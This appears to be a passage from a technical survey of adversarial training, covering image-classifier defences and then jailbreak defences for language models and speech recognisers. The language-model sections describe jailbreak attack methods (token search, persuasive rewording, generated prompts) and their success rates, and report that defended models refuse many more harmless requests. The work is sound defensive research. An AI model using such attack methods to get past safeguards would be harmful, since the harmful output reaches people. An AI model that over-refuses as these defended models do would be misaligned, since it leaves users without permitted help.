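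| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.84% | 50.47% | 13 h 49 min |
| CIFAR-10 | FIRE | 85.98% | 51.45% | 11 h 00 min |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 59.62% | 25.89% | 13 h 49 min |
| CIFAR-100 | FIRE | 61.03% | 26.42% | 11 h 10 min |

The gain in robust accuracy is about one point on CIFAR-10 and half a point on CIFAR-100, and part of it may come from tuning. Picot and colleagues chose FIRE's weight of 12 from their own CIFAR-10 experiments but kept the published weight of 6 for TRADES. At these settings, FIRE penalises small changes about four times as strongly as TRADES. An existing method based on early stopping reached 51.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above FIRE, though it took 42 hours.

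They suggest that FIRE trains faster because its penalty takes five operations instead of six. This is unlikely to explain a 20% saving, because passes through the network account for nearly all the computation. Differences between the two code bases are a more likely cause.

### Worst-case mutual information

A worst-case criterion can also apply to features. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, train an encoder g without labels to solve

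maximise over g: minimum over X′ of I(X′; g(X′)).

Here X′ is the set of inputs after an attacker has changed each one by at most ε. The encoder should keep as much information about its input as possible even after the most damaging change. A second network estimates this mutual information, and training alternates between perturbing the images to lower the estimate and updating the encoder to raise it.

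Zhu and colleagues prove that if K classes are equally common, no classifier that uses these features can have a robust accuracy above

(I_worst + log 2) / log K,

where I_worst is the minimum in the objective. The most robust of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by this measure had an estimated I_worst of 1.08, which limits its robust accuracy to 77.0%. Their robust networks actually reached about 50%.

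High worst-case information is therefore necessary for robustness but not sufficient. An encoder that copies the image keeps all the information about X′, so no other encoder can score higher, yet a classifier that uses the copy can still be as fragile as any other. In practice, the encoder's limited size and the imperfect information estimate rule out this solution. The objective also has no term for the distance to the decision boundary, so an attacker can change the prediction while the features keep their information.

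Zhu and colleagues argue that their measure is better suited to adversarial attacks than Fisher information, which captures only average sensitivity to very small changes. Their objective also keeps information about the input, which the Fisher penalty removes.

They tested the encoders on CIFAR-10 by training a small classifier on the features, with PGD attacks of up to 8/255:

| Encoder | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
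|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutual information | Standard | 58.77% | 0.22% |
| Ordinary mutual information | Adversarially trained | 29.75% | 15.08% |
| Worst-case mutual information | Standard | 62.54% | 14.06% |
| Worst-case mutual information | Standard, stopped early | 51.59% | 27.53% |
| Worst-case mutual information | Adversarially trained | 52.34% | 31.52% |
| Whole network adversarially trained with labels | – | 70.71% | 40.50% |

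The worst-case encoder gives some robustness even with a standard classifier, and it improves clean accuracy by almost four points. Stopping the classifier's training when accuracy under attack is highest raises that accuracy to 27.53% but lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. Training the classifier adversarially then adds only about four points under attack. The best result, 31.52%, is nine points below the accuracy from adversarially training the whole network. AutoAttack would probably lower all of these accuracies under attack.

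## Do these methods carry over to language and speech models?

Min-max adversarial training carries over to language models, but text consists of discrete tokens, so the inner search has to change. Most current methods perturb the model's internal vectors instead of its prompts. These methods sharply reduce the success of many known attacks, but other kinds still succeed, and the trained models often refuse more harmless requests. In speech recognition, a feature penalty has contributed modestly to a larger defence.

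### What a language model has to withstand

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts a probability for every possible next token. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that robustness means something different for language models, which should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. An attacker therefore doesn't need to stay close to the original wording.

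Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful reply y₋ and a refusal y₊. The attack looks for an altered prompt x′ that maximises log p(y₋ | x′), the log-probability of the harmful reply. In the form that *MixAT* (2025) gives, the weight update then minimises

E[ log p(y₋ | x′) − log p(y₊ | x′) ] − E[ log p(y | x) ].

The second term averages over ordinary questions with good answers and keeps the model useful. The attack maximises only the first term, so the attacker and the trainer have different objectives, as in the non-zero-sum training of Robey and colleagues.

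### The cost of searching over tokens

PGD changes each pixel by a small step, but a token can only be swapped for another token. Adding 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts, so attacks rely on heuristic searches that test many candidates. *MixAT* reports that training with such a search took over 100 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The kind of search attack used in training never succeeded against the resulting model, but persuasive rewording succeeded on 65% of harmful requests. For 77.5% of the requests, at least one of the tested attacks succeeded.

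### Perturbing embeddings

A language model's first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a vector that can take any value. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) runs PGD on these vectors, usually with a limit ε on the ℓ2 length of each vector's change. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters this way in 13 to 17 minutes each. Their set-up differed from that of the token-search training, so the comparison is rough.

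The approach did little for earlier text classifiers. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, PGD on embeddings raised a film-review classifier's accuracy under word substitutions from 17.82% to 19.92%. Limiting the perturbed embeddings to mixtures of synonyms lowered that accuracy to 15.13%. Training on real text with altered characters raised accuracy under the same character attack from 20.11% to 37.43%, but raised accuracy under word substitutions only from 17.82% to 22.36%.

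### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation to hidden states deeper in the network. Let h(x) be the hidden state at some layer, g the rest of the network, and ℓ the cross-entropy loss for a given reply. The objective, as *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) restates it, is

minimise over θ: E[ maximum over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(h(x) + δ), y₊) − ℓ(g(h(x) + δ), y₋) ].

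The difference is large when the refusal is unlikely and the harmful reply is likely. The attack maximizes the same objective that training minimizes, so this is a true min-max problem. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* used ε = 6 and 16 PGD steps, with perturbations at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24.

Like the layer-wise training of Szegedy and colleagues, this loses force if the model enlarges its hidden states, because the budget is fixed.

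### Why the budget does not describe a set of prompts

In image training, every point within the budget is an image an attacker could submit, as long as its pixel values are valid, but most points in embedding space don't correspond to any token. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A budget of 0.3 around the first contains infinitely many vectors but no other token, so the original prompt is the only real one within the budget. Hidden states have the same problem, because prompts of a given length produce only finitely many of them.

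The budget also excludes most real attacks. Translating a request or adding a paragraph usually changes the number of tokens, so the new hidden states are not in any ball around the original ones. So even solving the inner maximisation exactly would give no guarantee against jailbreaks. In their version of CAT, Hu and colleagues set ε to infinity and controlled the attack's strength only through its number of steps.

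Fu and Wang offer a partial explanation of why the training helps anyway. They study a simplified transformer without the usual non-linear functions, which learns a linear regression from N examples in its prompt. The attacker moves M of these examples by up to ρ each. Up to constant factors and an added constant, the error under attack is at most

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix and ε is the embedding budget in training. With singular values of 2 and 1, the fraction Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) is 17 at ε = 0, 8.5 at ε = 1 and 1 at ε = 2. A larger embedding budget therefore lowers the bound on attacks against the input, at least if the embedding matrix stays the same. But the attacker in this model also makes small continuous changes, so the theorem does not explain robustness to discrete changes of wording.

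### Results on language models

The published tests mostly use open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

*MixAT* addresses the mismatch by rewording each harmful request, then perturbing the embeddings of the reworded version. On the chat model Zephyr-7B, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded was 15% after this training, compared with 67.5% after CAT and 100% without a defence.

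Hu and colleagues then tested similar models with a stronger attack. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, to write prompts that would naturally come before a harmful reply. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates training prompts this way and applies CAT to them. The table shows attack success on 100 harmful requests for Llama 3 8B. "Any attack" counts the requests for which at least one of five attacks succeeded, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

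| Training | Token search | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack | Compliance with harmless requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Latent | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| MixAT with token search | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
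| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

CAT and latent training stop nearly all the random variations but very few of the generated prompts. Training only on generated prompts is weak against the random variations instead, so DAT needs both parts. DAT's advantage comes partly from training on prompts produced by the same technique as the strongest test attack, though for different harmful requests. On Qwen2.5 14B, DAT lowered the rate at which at least one attack succeeded from 100% to 18%, but also lowered compliance with harmless requests from 74.8% to 46.4%.

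Both the number and the choice of prompts matter. Training on 16 generated prompts per harmful behaviour instead of one reduced the success rate of the generated-prompt attack from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts gave 39% robustness to this attack, compared with 78% for the 16 most effective.

Every defence makes the model refuse more of the harmless XSTest requests, which resemble harmful ones, but MMLU scores barely change in any row. A model can therefore become much less useful without a large drop in its multiple-choice scores.

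### Searching for the largest change in features

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary latent training prepares a model for too few kinds of harmful reply, because each attack aims at one fixed text. Its own attack has no target text. It adds a vector v of length 1, multiplied by a strength λ, to an early hidden state and measures the average shift in a later hidden state over harmful prompts. With K vectors, the average shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the attack maximises C's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. The attack therefore favours large shifts in different directions.

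This is a worst-case criterion on the features themselves. With a single vector and a small λ, the attack would find the direction that the average Jacobian between the two layers amplifies most, much like Roth and colleagues' operator-norm search. The weight update then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under every vector.

The harmfulness scores below run from 0 to 100 and are averages over seven attacks. Benchmark accuracy is an average over three tests of general ability.

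| Model | Training | Harmfulness score | Harmless requests refused | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 29.4 | 5.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Latent, fixed target | 10.2 | 21.5% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Latent, no target | 4.1 | 12.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 15.7 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent, fixed target | 6.6 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent, no target | 4.2 | 19.5% | 63.1% |
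| Mistral 7B | None | 50.8 | 1.2% | 58.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Latent, fixed target | 12.7 | 4.7% | 56.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Latent, no target | 5.3 | 4.2% | 57.3% |

Much of the gain seems to come from the diversity of the vectors. On Qwen2.5, training against the 64 most dissimilar vectors made the model as robust as training against all 512. The seven attacks do not include the generated prompts that defeated ordinary latent training in Hu and colleagues' tests, so it is unclear whether the new method would withstand those prompts.

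### Giving more weight to difficult examples

All of these methods average the loss over training examples after finding a perturbation for each one. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace this average with a tilted loss. Their method, WARDEN, minimises

λr + (λ + κ) log E[ exp( L / (λ + κ) ) ],

where L is the adversarial loss on one example, r limits how far the weighting may depart from a plain average, and κ is a small constant for numerical stability. The sum λ + κ plays the part of 1/t in the tilted loss of the previous section, but the tilt now applies across examples instead of across perturbations. A small λ concentrates training on the examples with the highest losses.

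WARDEN can be added to several training methods, including CAPO, a variant of CAT that trains on preferences between replies. The next table shows four of the results, with attack success averaged over four attacks.

| Model and base method | Attack success | Harmless queries answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
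| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90% → 100% |

Zhang and colleagues present Llama 3's over-refusal as the main exception to their results, but Zephyr loses even more. Each test used only 40 harmful requests and 40 harmless queries, so small differences are weak evidence. The weighting also has to be chosen carefully, since holding λ at 5 on Mistral with CAPO gave an average attack success of 53.6%, worse than the plain average.

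### Penalties on language models

None of these language-model studies tests a Fisher-type penalty. The closest to a sensitivity penalty is a term that Fu and Wang add to CAT, based on their theorem:

β Σᵢ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

Here σ̄ is the mean of the embedding matrix's singular values. Like the partial-isometry penalty, the term raises small singular values and lowers large ones. But it depends only on the embedding weights, not on how the rest of the model responds to input changes, so it does not measure Fisher information.

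The win rate below is the share of replies that a judge model preferred to those of an older reference model.

| Model | Token-search success: none / CAT / with penalty | Win rate: none / CAT / with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% / 12.6% / 16.4% | 76.9% / 36.7% / 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% / 7.4% / 7.6% | 91.0% / 15.8% / 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% / 23.6% / 15.6% | 86.7% / 67.5% / 65.8% |
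| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% / 3.4% / 2.4% | 86.0% / 45.7% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% / 20.6% / 16.8% | 91.1% / 77.1% / 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% / 18.0% / 16.0% | 64.0% / 41.8% / 40.4% |

CAT reduces the quality of ordinary replies on every model, most severely on Mistral. The penalty appears to restore much of the lost quality on Vicuna. However, Fu and Wang also cut the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1 in the runs with the penalty, and that change alone could explain the improvement. Varying β between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect, which also casts doubt on the penalty's role.

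The training objective of Chen and colleagues includes a term closer to Fisher information. On harmless prompts, it penalises the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of the trained model under a hidden-state perturbation δ. The two models are identical at the start of training, so for small δ the divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the hidden state. Like TRADES, this term measures sensitivity along the attack's directions rather than the trace of F.

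A trace penalty would also reflect the worst case less closely than it does for image classifiers. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the trace can be up to 49,999 times the largest eigenvalue, compared with nine times for ten classes, provided the prompt's embeddings contain at least 49,999 numbers. The ratio could be far lower when only a few next tokens are likely.

### How the cost grows with model size

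Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how the computation needed for adversarial training grows with model size. Canale reanalyzed public data from Howe and colleagues, who adversarially trained eight text classifiers from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The reanalysis was preregistered, meaning that Canale fixed the method before looking at the results. It measured the computation needed to lower the success rate of a token-search attack to 10% while keeping clean accuracy within two points of its starting value, including the computation used to search for adversarial examples.

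On the main task, spam detection, defence computation grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it needed roughly 33 times as much defence computation. Pretraining computation grows in proportion to model size in this family, so defence computation as a share of pretraining computation fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. Larger models needed fewer training examples, but each example took more computation.

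The exponents were 0.35 for film-review sentiment and, for two simple tasks, 0.40 (PasswordMatch) and 0.49 (WordLength). The WordLength exponent was too uncertain to classify under the preregistered rule. When training used a weaker attack that inserted random tokens, no model reached the 10% target against the token search. The lowest attack success rate was between 15% and 35%.

These are narrow classification tasks with the same kind of attack in training and testing, so the results are weak evidence about chat models. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the training attacks grew stronger more slowly for the small models. Canale notes that these differences probably inflate the cost for small models and so make the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has a wide interval, from −0.37 to 0.87. The test attack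 had a fixed strength, and Canale cites Howe and colleagues' finding that attackers gain more from extra computation than defenders do.

### A feature penalty for speech recognition

Sound is continuous, so PGD can perturb a recording directly. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where an organisation fine-tunes a public speech recogniser and keeps the result private. An attacker can still build perturbations on the public model and use them against the private one. The perturbation budget keeps the change to each audio sample in the recording below about 4.5% of the recording's root-mean-square level.

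Their penalty is

(1/d) ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²,

where h_t gives the d features of the private model and h_b those of the frozen public model. It resembles noise matching, with an attack in place of random noise and a fixed reference in place of the model's own clean features. The fixed reference prevents the private model from lowering the penalty by shrinking all its features. However, the penalty also discourages useful changes to the clean features during fine-tuning. Nafez and colleagues call it "Latent Jacobian Regularization", but it doesn't compute a Jacobian and covers only the attack's direction, so it is not an average-case penalty.

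The full method adds this penalty to adversarial training on two kinds of perturbation, one built on the public model and the other on both models together. The table gives word error rates, averaged over four recognisers and three languages. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

| Training | Clean speech | Attacks built on the public model |
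|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| Full method | 18.9% | 27.8% |

Little of the improvement comes from the penalty. Nafez and colleagues removed it for nine combinations of model and language, and the average error under attack rose from 28.4% to 31.4%. Adversarial training with no penalty, using only perturbations built on the public model, gave an average error of 27.3% on the same nine combinations.

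The simpler training protects less well than the full method against an attacker who knows the defence and trains a substitute for the private model. On six combinations, such attacks caused an average error of 56.7% after the simpler training and 43.1% after the full method. Attacks built on the public model caused an average error of 24.0% after the full method.
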